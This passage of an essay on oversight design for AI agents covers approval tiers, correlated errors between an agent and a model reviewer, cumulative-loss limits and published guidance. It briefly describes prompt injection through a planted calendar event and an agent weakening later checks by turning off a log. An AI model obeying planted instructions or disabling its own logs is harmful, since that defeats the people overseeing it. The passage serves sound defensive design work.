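Only the last of these calls for approval. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios with seven model families, software that enforced pauses for approval blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Its usability score was 75–92% in scenarios where the action was authorised, so it interfered with some legitimate work.

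Sometimes there is no time to ask a person before the agent acts. For these cases, Ghanem proposes that a responsible person decide in advance what the agent may do and within what limits. For example, an agent could block a suspicious network address immediately if the block expires automatically. The person approves the limits once, and someone later reviews a sample of the agent's actions.

A second model is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Let *b* be the chance that the agent makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that an error gets through is

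E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance is positive when the actions that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half of all actions are easy and half are hard. The agent never errs on the easy ones and errs on 4% of the hard ones, while the reviewer would miss 2% of errors on easy actions and 18% on hard ones. Multiplying the average rates, 2% and 10%, gives an estimate that 0.2% of actions are errors the reviewer misses. The true figure is 0.36%, because all of the agent's errors are on hard actions. The reviewer therefore stops 82% of errors instead of 90%, which raises the cost of asking first from 5 to 6.6.

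Ghanem cites research by Goel and others which found that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Ordinary software avoids some of these shared errors because it doesn't rely on a model's guess. For example, a program can check whether a backup exists, although it can't determine whether the user wanted the data deleted.

Exposure to attackers matters because they can plant instructions that make a harmless-looking action serve their purpose. Ghanem would always have a person decide whether to allow an action that could weaken the checks on later ones, such as turning off a log.

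Some risks depend on what happens across a whole session. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog discusses Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a planted calendar event, a tool that reads the calendar and another that runs code. The post suggests that software could treat a session as contaminated once the agent has read untrusted content, and require more approvals from then on.

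Small losses can also add up without any single action crossing a threshold. Deleting one old photo may not warrant asking the user first, but deleting 10,000 probably does. An hourly limit on how many files the agent may delete would catch this even if each deletion's risk score were correct.

### Tiers in published guidance

Bengio and colleagues recommend matching human oversight to an action's "risk, reversibility, and sensitivity". Their advice to companies that deploy agents replaces sensitivity with "complexity", which suggests the list isn't settled. They also report that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries set by the user. Visibility to outsiders and ownership aren't among these triggers, although a user could set boundaries that cover them.

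They also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for actions that are easy to undo, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent that has deleted 300 files without a mistake could plausibly have an error rate of 1%. If each mistake caused an unrecoverable loss of 1,000, the expected loss would be 10 per deletion.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for developers who use Amazon's cloud services, describes three tiers:

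| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent goes ahead |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent goes ahead and the operator knows about it |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | A person must approve the action first |

An automated filter removes actions that violate policy before they reach a person, so reviewers can focus on ambiguous cases. Each approval request should include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the request goes to someone else or the software falls back on a safe default.

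Read literally, these tiers require approval to delete a worthless temporary file that has no backup, because the deletion is irreversible. They would also let an agent post a medium-risk public comment and notify the operator, who might learn of the comment only after other people have read it. Holding such comments as drafts would fix this without adding another tier. The default action when no reviewer is available also needs care, since doing nothing is wrong while a computer is leaking data.

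### The case for fewer categories

Each added property is another label someone can get wrong. If each label is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are correct for 73% of actions, and all six for only 53%. Even with a single reversibility scale, Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer changed most of the draft labels in the middle of the scale.

Assessing more properties can also mean more prompts. Suppose an agent asks for approval whenever any property looks risky, and each assessment wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions. With three independent properties, the agent asks unnecessarily about 14% of harmless actions, and with six, about 26%. The extra prompts would add to approval fatigue.

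Predictability matters too. A user can remember that an agent asks before it deletes, publishes or spends. A rule based on six yes-or-no properties has 64 combinations, and the user may not know why the agent asked about one file and not another. A developer would also find it hard to test them all.

The Model Context Protocol post suggests testing a new label by whether it would change what the software does. A reversibility label passes if it makes the software save a copy before an irreversible deletion. A visibility label passes if it makes the software keep a message in drafts, and an ownership label passes if it changes who gets asked. A label that only adds another warning to the same prompt is probably not worth the extra errors.

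Software can use several properties without showing them all to the user. It might check for a backup, identify the owner and look up who will receive a message, then choose among four responses: go ahead, save a copy, hold a draft or ask the user. This keeps the agent's behaviour fairly simple, but the checks can still be wrong.

Some safeguards require very little sorting of actions by risk. Claude Code already saves a copy of every file before editing it. An email program could similarly hold every message from an agent for two minutes, without having to predict which ones the user will regret. The delay would be a nuisance in a fast conversation with a customer, though.
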